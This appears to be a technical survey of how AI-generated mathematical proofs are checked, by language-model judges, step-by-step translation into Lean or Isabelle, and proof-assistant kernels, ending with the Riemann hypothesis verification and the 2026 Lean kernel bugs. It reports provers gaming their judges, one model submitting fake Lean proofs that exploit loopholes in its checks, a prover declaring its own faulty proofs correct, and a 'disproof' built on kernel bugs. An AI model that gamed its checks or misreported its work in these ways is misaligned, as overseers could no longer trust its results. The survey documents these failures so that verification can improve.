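This classification has no separate category for existence claims, but one of the benchmark's examples depends on one. The task is to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof shows that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and so must be a circle, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked this as a fatal error. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number. If n is the largest, then n² cannot be larger than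 n, so n = 1. Every inference is correct, but there is no largest number. The available counts do not show how often checkers miss such gaps.

On cited theorems, the evidence from research mathematics conflicts with the evidence from the exam problems. According to the referees' summary in *First Proof Second Batch*, 12 of the 39 proofs contained at least one citation that was wrong, did not support the claim or did not exist. One submission relied on two lemmas that it presented as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the sources it cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one. *QED* also reports that, without a separate citation check, a high percentage of the citations strong models supplied in research-level proofs were faulty.

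A checker that accepts cited results as premises will pass every step built on them. In Sun's test, all the simpler checkers accepted a proof that stated a false theorem as a known fact. The theorem was that when one space covers another k times, a certain numerical invariant is always k times as large. This holds for finite complexes but not for the infinite ones in the proof. The agent that had to supply a proof or a source for each outside result caught the error. For the First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues also let their checker search the web and told it to confirm that the proof used each cited result correctly.

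The referees also noticed that AI-written proofs tended to treat routine parts in great detail and pass over the hardest steps, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments". This makes checking harder, because most steps will pass any reasonable checker and their average quality is weak evidence that the theorem has been proved.

### Training a prover against a fallible judge

Training a prover on a judge's verdicts also rewards wrong proofs the judge accepts. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* suggests that its trained judges may have improved mainly by recognising poor style, such as missing justifications, rather than by reasoning better about the mathematics. A prover trained on such a judge could earn more reward by improving its style without making its arguments more correct.

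Asking the prover to judge its own proofs does not remove the need for a separate verifier. *DeepSeekMath-V2* found that its prover tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier found faults. The developers therefore changed the reward so that the prover scored best when it wrote a correct proof and assessed it accurately. This encourages the prover to find and fix errors before finishing, but the accuracy of its assessments is still measured against the verifier's judgment.

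The International Mathematical Olympiad was an unusually clean test because official graders marked the proofs. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained an NVIDIA model largely with DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design, but without the part for self-assessment. During the contest, two versions of the model each judged every candidate proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. The system worked entirely in prose and scored 30 points out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, one more than the threshold for gold.

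The official graders gave four of its six proofs full marks and the other two 1 point out of 7 each, for a total of 30. The system's own verifiers had estimated about 32 points, and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards also arrived at about 32. Both had given too much credit to the same two proofs, on problems 3 and 6, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a shared blind spot. A different set of model judges would not have revealed the mistake, which came to light only because people graded the proofs.

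Benchmarks have the same weakness when a model does the grading. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), which tests newer models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Pro on theoretical computer science, reports a top score of 71 percent. An automated verifier graded the proofs, with instructions developed using 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs that experts had reviewed. If a prover learns to write errors that the verifier misses, its benchmark score rises along with its reward.

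Training a model against a program that checks its proofs can also go wrong. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that wrote Lean proofs and whose pass rate rose sharply around the 80th step of training, because it was submitting fake proofs that exploited loopholes in the checks. The developers wrote a program to detect these tricks and resumed training from the 80th step, and the cheating largely stopped. A program could detect the tricks because the loopholes were definite patterns in code. When a language model judging written proofs is too lenient towards a plausible leap, there is no such pattern to search for, so a mathematician has to read the proof.

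## Steps translated one at a time into a proof assistant

Language models that judge written proofs accept plausible but unjustified steps, which a proof assistant's kernel would reject. Several systems therefore keep the written proof but check each step in a proof assistant. This check is useful only if the step is translated into code correctly.

### The procedure and an example

A language model translates the step into Lean or Isabelle, a task called autoformalisation. The step's premises become the hypotheses of a small theorem, and its conclusion becomes the goal. An automated prover, today usually another language model, then looks for a proof, and in some systems also for a disproof. The proof assistant checks whatever the prover finds. The verdict is "correct" if there is a proof, "incorrect" if there is a disproof, and "could not be verified" if the prover finds neither or the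 translation fails.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, give a simple example. A shirt costs $14.40 after a discount of 60 percent, and a model concludes that the original price was $36. With shortened names, the formal statement is:

```
theorem step (sale original : ℝ)
    (h₀ : sale = 14.40)
    (h₁ : sale = 0.4 * original) :
    original = 36 := by sorry
```

The prover replaced `sorry` with a three-line proof, so the step is correct. But the written step, "So, the original price of the shirt was $36", contains neither hypothesis. The translator had to take both from the problem, and the verdict depends on how it did so.

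| Written step | Hypothesis about the discount | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The price was $36 (right) | sale = 0.4 × original | Correct |
| The price was $24 (wrong) | sale = 0.4 × original | Incorrect |
| The price was $24 (wrong) | sale = 0.6 × original | Correct |
| The price was $36 (right) | none | Incorrect |

If the translator makes the same mistake as the solution and reads "60 percent off" as "60 percent of", the wrong price passes. Lean's proof is valid, but it relies on a hypothesis that the problem doesn't support. If the translator leaves out the discount, nothing connects the two prices, and a correct step fails because any other original price is a counterexample.

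### StepProof

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) treats every sentence of a written proof as a claim to verify in Isabelle. Once a sentence passes, its formal version becomes part of the context for the next one. If a sentence fails, the user can rewrite it without losing the earlier ones, or put it on hold and continue as if it were true. At the end, Isabelle checks that the sentences together prove the theorem.

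The main test used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with correct solutions. Llama 3 8B, a small model, translated the solutions. With one attempt per sentence, 6.1 percent of the solutions passed in full, compared with 5.3 percent when the model translated each solution all at once. With up to ten retries for every failed sentence, 27.9 percent passed in full. Half of the solutions had no sentences that passed.

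Since the solutions were correct, all these failures were false alarms. The test included no wrong solutions, so it can't measure how often StepProof would accept one. The model and the library were also weak. Hu and colleagues used only Isabelle's basic library and expect a larger one to help considerably.

Part of the trouble is that many sentences in a proof make no claim, and some rely on a later sentence. One solution in number theory included "Make sure you see why this is the case." It also multiplied both sides of a congruence by 7 and used an inverse of 7 to argue that this could be reversed, but didn't explain why the inverse exists until the next sentence. Hu and colleagues deleted or reordered such sentences in 100 solutions, and the number that passed in full rose from 6 to 12. They also report that StepProof still handles structured arguments poorly, because it works through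 sentences in order.

### Safe and the FormalStep benchmark

Safe uses Lean to check finished solutions. GPT-4o translates each step, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model from 2024, makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Safe does not try to disprove steps. It assigns each step one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved.

To build the FormalStep benchmark, Liu and colleagues ran this procedure on Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 competition problems. Of the 43,652 steps, 30,809 were translated into valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 25,017 of those, or 81 percent. GPT-4o-mini judged that 5,733 of the statements matched their steps poorly. Depending on how many of those 5,733 were proved, between 44 and 57 percent of all steps had a proved statement that matched them reasonably well.

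A proved step is weak evidence that the whole solution is correct. Of the proved steps, 57 percent came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40 percent of the steps the prover failed to prove. The gap is small partly because a solution with one mistake can contain many correct steps, and partly because translations and provers fail on correct steps too.

Liu and colleagues therefore don't reject a solution when a step fails. A small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score. Safe chooses the best of five solutions by combining this score with that of a process reward model, which judges the prose steps. The neural network's score helps to select an answer but doesn't certify that it is correct. On 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 reached the right answer 60.0 percent of the time with Safe, 58.1 percent with the best reward model alone, and 49.1 percent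 with a single solution, so the formal checks added about two percentage points over the reward model.

### HERMES

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets a model call the checker while it is still reasoning. When the model reaches a step it considers critical, it states the step in English with the relevant context. A translator has up to four attempts to write a Lean statement that compiles. Another call translates the Lean back into English, and the model judges whether the two versions agree. A prover then tries to prove the statement and its negation in parallel, with up to four attempts.

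HERMES returns one of the three verdicts, and the model continues, revises the step or proceeds with caution. Verified steps go into a memory, and the three most relevant ones become hypotheses in later translations. This lets later steps build on earlier ones, but a mistranslated step that passes verification can also become a hypothesis.

The table gives the percentage of right answers with one attempt per problem. AIME is an American competition with 30 problems, and HARDMath2 covers graduate-level applied mathematics.

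| Test set | DeepSeek-V3.2 | with HERMES | o3-mini | with HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 97.2 |
| CollegeMath | 79.8 | 83.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 86.7 |
| HARDMath2 | 25.6 | 33.6 | 23.2 | 31.3 |

The gain on AIME is six problems for DeepSeek-V3.2 and seven for o3-mini. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.1, replacing the trained prover with Lean's built-in automation lowered the AIME score from 66.7 to 50 percent.

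These tests score only the final answer, so they show that formal feedback helps a model reach it but don't measure how often a wrong step passes. HERMES also checks only what the model submits. DeepSeek-V3.2 called the checker 5.5 times per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 times on AIME.

### What "could not be verified" means

A proof or a disproof settles the formal statement, so the only remaining doubt is whether the translation was right. An inconclusive verdict may mean that the step is false, the translation is bad, or the prover is too weak to prove a true statement.

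Suppose 5 percent of steps are wrong, and a system confirms 80 percent of the right steps, refutes half of the wrong ones and returns "could not be verified" for the rest. Out of 1,000 steps, 190 right ones and 25 wrong ones come back unverified, so an unverified step has about a 12 percent chance of being wrong. That is more than twice the rate for steps in general, but most unverified steps are correct.

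No fixed rule works well for steps that the formal tools cannot handle. If the system rejected them, a correct proof of 20 steps would pass only about 1 percent of the time. If it accepted them, half of the wrong steps would pass, and a prover trained against the system could earn rewards by writing steps that are hard to translate. HERMES instructs the model to check these steps itself, so checking them again depends on a language model's judgement.

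Researchers disagree about which cause is most common. In HERMES, translation accounted for more than 60 percent of the inconclusive verdicts when the translator had one attempt, but for 10 percent or less when it had several. The rest were statements that the prover could neither prove nor refute. In *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2026), translation was the main problem. In its best configuration, 53 percent of 1,737 steps from undergraduate proofs had no error, 39 percent had a faulty translation, and the prover failed on another 6 percent. In the remaining 2 percent, the prover proved the negation, which pointed to a fault in the written step.

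The difference may lie in how strictly each system checks its translations. Human auditors found that only 86 percent of the translations that passed HERMES's own check were faithful on MATH-500, and 80 percent on AIME. Some of the statements its prover failed on may therefore have been mistranslations. The area of mathematics also matters. Of 100 steps that HERMES could neither prove nor disprove, 30 were in geometry, for which Mathlib has about 5,800 declarations, compared with more than 56,000 for algebra.

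A translation can go wrong when the step depends on something said much earlier. *Pipeline for Verifying LLM-Generated Mathematical Solutions* (Sazonova, Shmelkin and colleagues, 2026) mentions problems in which someone eats a whole number of cakes, and later steps use this without saying so. The step "more than one cake and fewer than three, so two" is true of whole numbers, but it becomes false if the translator lets the number of cakes be any real number.

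Better translators and provers will make inconclusive verdicts rarer, but Church and Turing's result rules out a prover that settles every statement. Only restricted kinds of statement, such as linear inequalities between real numbers, have procedures that always reach an answer. When a verdict is inconclusive, the author can split the step further or reword it. *LeanSide* (2026), a system for students, has them revise and clarify their written proofs while the formal version develops alongside.

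### Formal proofs that skip the written steps

Suppose a solution says that 2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 16, so x = 7. The middle equation is wrong, since 2x is 14. A prover that only has to show that 2x + 3 = 17 implies x = 7 will still succeed, because that implication is true. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that proving *a* implies *c* does not establish that *a* implies *b* or that *b* implies *c*.

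Cabral and colleagues show how easily this happens in Lean. Their example is a proof that if x⁵ + 7x³ + 5x ≥ x⁴ + x² + 8, then x ≥ 0. The written proof assumes that x is negative and then takes three steps: the left side is negative, the right side is positive, and so the inequality fails. In the Lean version, a single call to `linarith` covers all three steps, so Lean proves the theorem without checking each one separately.

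Checking one sentence at a time does not fully prevent this. StepProof lets each step use everything that came before it, so a prover could derive x = 7 from 2x + 3 = 17 and ignore the equation in between. Cabral and colleagues saw this in a proof that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. The written proof sets n = 2k + 1, expands n² to 4k² + 4k + 1, and factors that as 4k(k + 1) + 1. When the prover had access to all the earlier lines, it went back to n = 2k + 1, which made the expansion redundant.

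ProofFlow prevents such shortcuts by following the dependency graph. One model extracts the graph from the written proof. Another turns each step into a separate Lean lemma whose only hypotheses are the conclusions and conditions that the graph allows. A third model tries to prove each lemma. In the example with x = 7, the first lemma would state that 2x + 3 = 17 implies 2x = 16, and the prover could refute it.

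Cabral and colleagues tested ProofFlow, which translates a proof one step at a time, on 184 undergraduate theorems. They scored each step on how well its translation matched the original, and gave it zero if the code failed to compile or used the wrong premises. ProofFlow averaged 0.545. A version that did not restrict the premises each step could use averaged 0.417, and translating the whole proof at once averaged 0.279. These figures somewhat overstate ProofFlow's advantage, because it satisfies the condition on premises by design and a whole-proof translation scored zero if any part failed to compile. All the code compiled for 57 percent of the whole-proof translations and 37.5 percent of ProofFlow's.

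Other systems impose similar rules. *LeanPRM* (2026), which generates training data for checkers, forbids covering several written claims with "one opaque automation call". *LeanTutor* (2026) requires each step of a student's proof to become a single Lean tactic.

Following the graph doesn't reveal a mistake in the proof if the translator corrects it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) planted small errors in written proofs, such as changing 2x = 14 to 2x = 16, and deleted the justifications of some steps. A faithful translation would contain the wrong equation or leave the gap open. All seven systems they tested, including ProofFlow, often restored the original instead, because the models had learned from correct proofs.

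### Comparisons with judges that read prose

Sazonova and colleagues ask a model to write its solution as a list of lemmas. Other models translate and prove each lemma in Lean, and a script links them into a complete proof. In an early test on easy problems without geometry, they compared this approach with asking a Qwen model whether a solution was correct. The test had 50 correct solutions and 150 that were wrong, badly explained or attached to the wrong problem.

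| Checker | Correct solutions accepted (of 50) | Faulty solutions accepted (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reading the prose | 50 | 85 |
| Lean, lemma by lemma | 43 | 0 |
| Lean, with a person's help | 50 | 0 |

On a later set of 150 problems, 98 percent of the solutions that passed were correct, but about 39 percent of the correct solutions failed. The set excluded most problems that are nearly impossible to formalise. Many of the failures were caused by small omissions, because Lean requires details that human readers can do without. Most false acceptances were on very easy problems, which Lean's automation can solve even if the written solution contributes nothing.

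Wang and colleagues' system, FaithSieve, uses Lean more selectively, to help a language model find the first error in a proof. It splits the proof into small transitions and has GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each one looks. It sends only the earliest suspicious transition and a few before it to Lean, because formal checks are resource-intensive. The claim to be proved depends on the type of step. For a division into cases, for example, the prover may have to show that the cases cover every possibility. FaithSieve counts a formal result only if the translation matches the written claim closely enough.

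FaithSieve gave exactly the right verdict on 285 of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 253 for GPT-5.4 alone. On 200 university-level proofs, FaithSieve got 169 exactly right and GPT-5.4 alone got 150. Using Lean thus improves the verdicts, but they still depend on GPT-5.4's judgment, because a wrong step that GPT-5.4 accepts may never reach the prover.

### Splitting a goal to find a formal proof

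Systems that write formal proofs also work in steps, but for a different purpose. In Draft, Sketch, and Prove, an early example from 2022, a language model drafts a proof in prose and turns it into a formal sketch with gaps, which an automated prover tries to fill. Wenda Li of the University of Edinburgh explains in Communications of the ACM's *Feedback Loops Guide AI to Proof Checking* that some gaps are too large for the prover, but new drafts are easy to generate, so the system can try many. A later version had GPT-4o add detail where the prover was stuck, which raised the number of problems solved on one test set from 85 to 93.

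More recent systems repeat the splitting. The theorem about odd squares could start from this sketch:

```
theorem odd_square (n k : ℤ) (h : n = 2 * k + 1) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by
  have s₁ : n ^ 2 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) + 1 := by sorry
  have s₂ : ∃ m : ℤ, k * (k + 1) = 2 * m := by sorry
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := s₂
  rw [s₁, hm]
  omega
```

Each `have` states an intermediate claim and leaves its proof open. The last three lines derive the theorem from the two claims, with `omega` doing the integer arithmetic. If Lean accepts the sketch, the theorem follows from s₁ and s₂, so the system can try to prove them separately. If it can't prove one, it writes a sketch for that claim too, and repeats this until the pieces are small enough to prove.

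A sketch can compile even if one of its claims is false. If s₂ used 4 * m instead of 2 * m, the last lines would still compile, but for k = 1 the product k(k + 1) is 2, which is not a multiple of 4. The prover could then use all its attempts on a claim that has no proof, so searching for a disproof at the same time is useful.

The 2025 systems DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Seed-Prover and Hilbert work with subgoals or lemmas in this way. In 2026 developers moved towards agents that edit Lean files, run Lean and respond to its error messages. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a recursive system of this type. Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang describe AxiomProver in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026). It takes a problem in prose or Lean and, when it succeeds, produces one file with the formal statement and another with the proof.

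These systems don't have to follow a written proof, even if they have one. *AIProver* (2026) instructs its agent to prove a step some other way if the written version does not translate directly. This is sensible if the goal is only to establish the theorem, but it means the agent may repair a faulty written proof without anyone noticing.

### A proof with 90 percent of its steps confirmed

If a system confirms 180 of the 200 steps in a written proof but cannot verify the other 20, the theorem is not certified, because a single false step among those 20 may invalidate the proof.

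What the system has established depends on whether it joined the steps together. If all 200 are in one Lean file that compiles, with `sorry` in place of the 20 missing proofs, then Lean has verified that the theorem holds if those 20 statements do. A referee can then concentrate on those 20 precise statements. If the system checked each step separately, as Safe does, it hasn't established even this conditional result, because nobody has confirmed that the conclusions of earlier steps match the premises of the later steps that use them.

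If each of the 20 open steps has a 12 percent chance of being wrong, as in the earlier example, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 8 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, it is 82 percent. The open steps are also likely to be harder than average, because routine parts are the easiest to translate and prove, and AI-written proofs, as the First Proof referees noticed, treat the difficult parts hastily. In the false proof that all triangles are isosceles, a system could confirm nearly everything except the claim that F lies between A and C.

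The percentage of confirmed steps is also easy to inflate. Splitting each of the 180 confirmed steps in two would raise it from 90 to almost 95 percent, but the same 20 steps would remain unconfirmed.

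## Complete formal proofs and the programs that check them

When an AI system writes an entire proof in Lean, no steps stay open, and premise 3 becomes a claim about one program, the kernel. In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it only as Lean code, so mathematicians had only the kernel's check to rely on. A prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it inappropriate to post anything so unreadable.

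### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type, much as 3 is a term of type ℕ. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of each. A proof that an object with a certain property exists is also a pair, containing the object and a proof that it has the property. The Lean proof about √2 used such a pair, `⟨m ^ 2, eqn.symm⟩`, to show that 2 divides n².

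The following theorem says that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The tactics build the term `fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left`, and the kernel checks only this term. It infers the term's type starting from the innermost parts. Since h is a proof of "p and q", `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p. `And.intro` combines proofs of two statements into a proof of both, in the order given, so the result proves "q and p". This matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a faulty tactic had built `And.intro h.left h.right` instead, the kernel would have inferred "p and q" and rejected the proof.

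According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, the inferred type must be "definitionally equal" to the stated one, so the kernel may calculate before it compares them. For example, the kernel accepts a proof of 4 = 4 as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because it evaluates 2 + 2 to 4.

The same check enforces the conditions under which correct steps form a correct proof. The kernel handles one declaration at a time and adds each one it accepts to a list called the environment. A term may cite only declarations already on the list, so the argument can't be circular. An assumption such as h is an input to a function, so no step outside that function can use it. A term also has to name every fact it uses.

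### Why only the kernel needs to be trusted

A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, if it produces proof terms in a small language that a simple program, the kernel, can check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* takes this definition from the computer scientist Adam Chlipala. The procedure that finds the terms, whether a tactic or a language model, can be arbitrarily complicated, unreliable or even adversarial without changing what the kernel's result means.

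Someone who relies on that verdict still trusts that Lean's logic is free of contradictions and that the kernel implements it correctly. They also trust the compiler that built the kernel, the library the kernel uses for arithmetic with large numbers, the operating system and the hardware. A user who checks a proof only inside Lean must trust the parts of Lean around the kernel as well, such as the one that translates source code into terms. To avoid this, the user can export the proof by writing all its declarations to a file that an outside checker can read. The user doesn't need to trust the exporting program, because the checker examines whatever is in the file and can display the theorem it found there.

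### Axioms and missing proofs

A term may also cite axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathematics in Lean normally uses three.

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction groups related objects together, as fractions group 1/2 with 2/4, related objects give the same group.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, this axiom supplies one.

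Anyone using Lean can declare more axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives an example of an axiom that states something false, which allows a two-line proof that 2 = 5. Lean can't test whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, but it records which axioms each theorem depends on.

The placeholder `sorry` works through the same mechanism. It inserts an axiom called `sorryAx`, which proves anything.

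```
theorem gap : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem headline : 5 = 2 + 2 := gap.symm
#print axioms headline
```

Lean gives a warning for the first theorem but not for the second, whose own proof is complete. The last line lists every axiom that `headline` depends on, directly or indirectly, and the list includes `sorryAx`. Authors can also run a long calculation in compiled code, which is faster than running it in the kernel. The result then depends on the whole compiler, and this dependence appears in the list as an extra axiom. A list with only the three standard axioms therefore rules out gaps, invented axioms and reliance on compiled calculations.

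The list is trustworthy only if the kernel checked every theorem. In Lean, authors can write programs that manipulate Lean itself, and according to Lean's reference manual, such a program can add a theorem that the kernel never checked. Replaying the compiled files through a fresh copy of the kernel exposes this.

### Buzzard's four questions

On November 12, 2026, Kevin Buzzard set out on Xena four questions to ask before believing that AI-generated Lean code proves a theorem.

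1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

For many papers in OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet worked through all four, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

The first question needs a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean. The third is separate because Lean's syntax is flexible. An author can redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns.

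Even checking that a Lean file compiles takes some care, because compiling it runs the programs in it. Before trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, since unknown code could in theory delete all the files on the machine. Malicious code that escaped the sandbox could also tamper with every later check.

The Lean developers' tool Comparator addresses the last three questions. The user writes a "challenge" file containing the trusted statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, the user also names the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox and exports the result, which contains terms to check and no programs to run. It then replays the exported proof through the kernel outside the sandbox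 and confirms that the theorem is the one in the challenge file. Lean's manual recommends this procedure for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated ones.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes complex numbers to complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero govern how the primes are distributed. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

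In Mathlib's version, every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or equals −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. The exception for 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis, among other results of their work on Mathlib, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before Alpöge's announcement. The first question was unusually easy to answer because specialists had vetted the statement in advance, with no particular proof in mind.

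Alpöge's code proves five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the analogous statement for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Two mathematicians published detailed records of their checks, Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The table combines their results.

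| Check | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Missing files, and proofs that Lean itself rejects |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones | Hidden gaps and invented axioms |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical | A doctored definition, for instance of the zeta function |
| Replay every module through the kernel | No rejections | Theorems added without a kernel check |
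| Compare the five theorems with a separate challenge file | All match | A theorem that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis |
| Check the export with nanoda, a separately written kernel | 1,484,729 declarations accepted | Bugs that only Lean's own kernel has |
| Check the export with con-leche, a kernel with a proof of consistency | Accepted | Flaws in Lean's logic, and programming errors in the checking algorithm |

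Sutherland's computers finished compiling the code on the day of the announcement. The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes, while the challenge file is 0.35 gigabytes. Nanoda checked the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche checked it in a little over three minutes on 64. Lean's own kernel, which uses a single thread, was still checking it when Sutherland last updated the page that evening.

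The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared all four of Buzzard's questions settled. By then Lean's official kernel had accepted the export too. Two independent tools had matched the theorem with Mathlib's statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. This last point matters because anyone can now check that file without running Alpöge's code. (A shortened proof of the same five theorems, posted on November 25, passed six kernels.)

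A few runs failed. The versions of con-leche and the related checker con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because it contained a kind of definition they did not support. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Neither outcome is evidence against the proof, since a sound checker can fail to accept a correct proof.

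Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding tool from the company whose model found the proof. This would be a serious conflict of interest if a language model decided whether the proof was correct, but the results come from the kernels, and Rubinstein and Sutherland published what others need to repeat the checks. A falsified report would also have to match the results that dozens of other people got on their own machines.

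### The kernel bugs of 2026

A proof that relied on a kernel bug has passed several of these checks. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

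*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) recounts that on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of "False", from which every statement follows. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain elaborate type definitions, so a meaningless expression could pass. De Moura classes this as a programming mistake because the rules of Lean's logic forbid the expression. Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the translation into terms catches the error first, so an author had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator gave no protection because the faulty definition survived export.

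Nanoda had a different bug, which its developer had fixed a week before the report on Lean's kernel. Kumar's file exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried that part of the code over. A second checker helps only where its mistakes differ from those of the first, as with language models that judge proofs.

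Some people proposed that Lean restrict which programs can send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could still write the compiled files by hand. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

The bug was one of several. A release six days earlier had fixed another, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that one did not affect people who used Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. Lean 3 never faced a search of this kind, though, so its kernel may have had bugs that nobody found.

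Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that designs with stored proofs put too much into the kernel. Isabelle follows a design that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, in which a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the program's rules of inference can create, so there is no need to store a proof term. Paulson compares storing proof terms to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and finding that the spare doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

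Two days later, de Moura's postmortem supplied some, namely the bugs that Selsam found and nanoda caught. But these bugs came from a deliberate search, and Paulson could fairly reply that no independent checker has yet exposed a false theorem that someone had believed. Storing the proof also helps people who distrust the original system. Because the Riemann proof exists as a file, people who distrusted Lean's kernel could check it with a different program. With a system that keeps only the theorem, they would have to rerun the original proof script in the same system.

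### Checkers with a proof of their own

Lean's developers responded partly with more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site launched in 2026 to compare them, listed 36 by December. Lean now comes with four checkers besides its own, and a single command runs a proof through all of them.

Extra checkers make an undetected bug less likely, but they can't rule one out. They also don't help if Lean's logic is itself contradictory, since they all implement it. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wanted a checker mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem. His *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a first attempt, which was meant to justify every step of every run. Whenever the program concluded that a term had a certain type, it also used a small built-in proof system to prove a matching fact about sets. Such a checker could contain mistakes and still be safe, because a wrong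 step would have no justification. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

Con-leche does this work once, in advance. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In outline, the model assigns a set to every type and an object to every term. Whenever con-leche accepts that a term has a certain type, the term's object belongs to that type's set. The model assigns "False" the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of "False".

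The guarantee does not make checking slower. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads and executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. An earlier result indicates how strong an assumption Lean needs. Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, proved Lean's logic consistent relative to ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, plus the existence of certain very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in those axioms would also affect much mathematics outside Lean.

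The proof also covers only con-leche's algorithm, so a bug in the compiler or the arithmetic library could still make the running program go wrong. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to occur in both languages to let the same wrong proof through.

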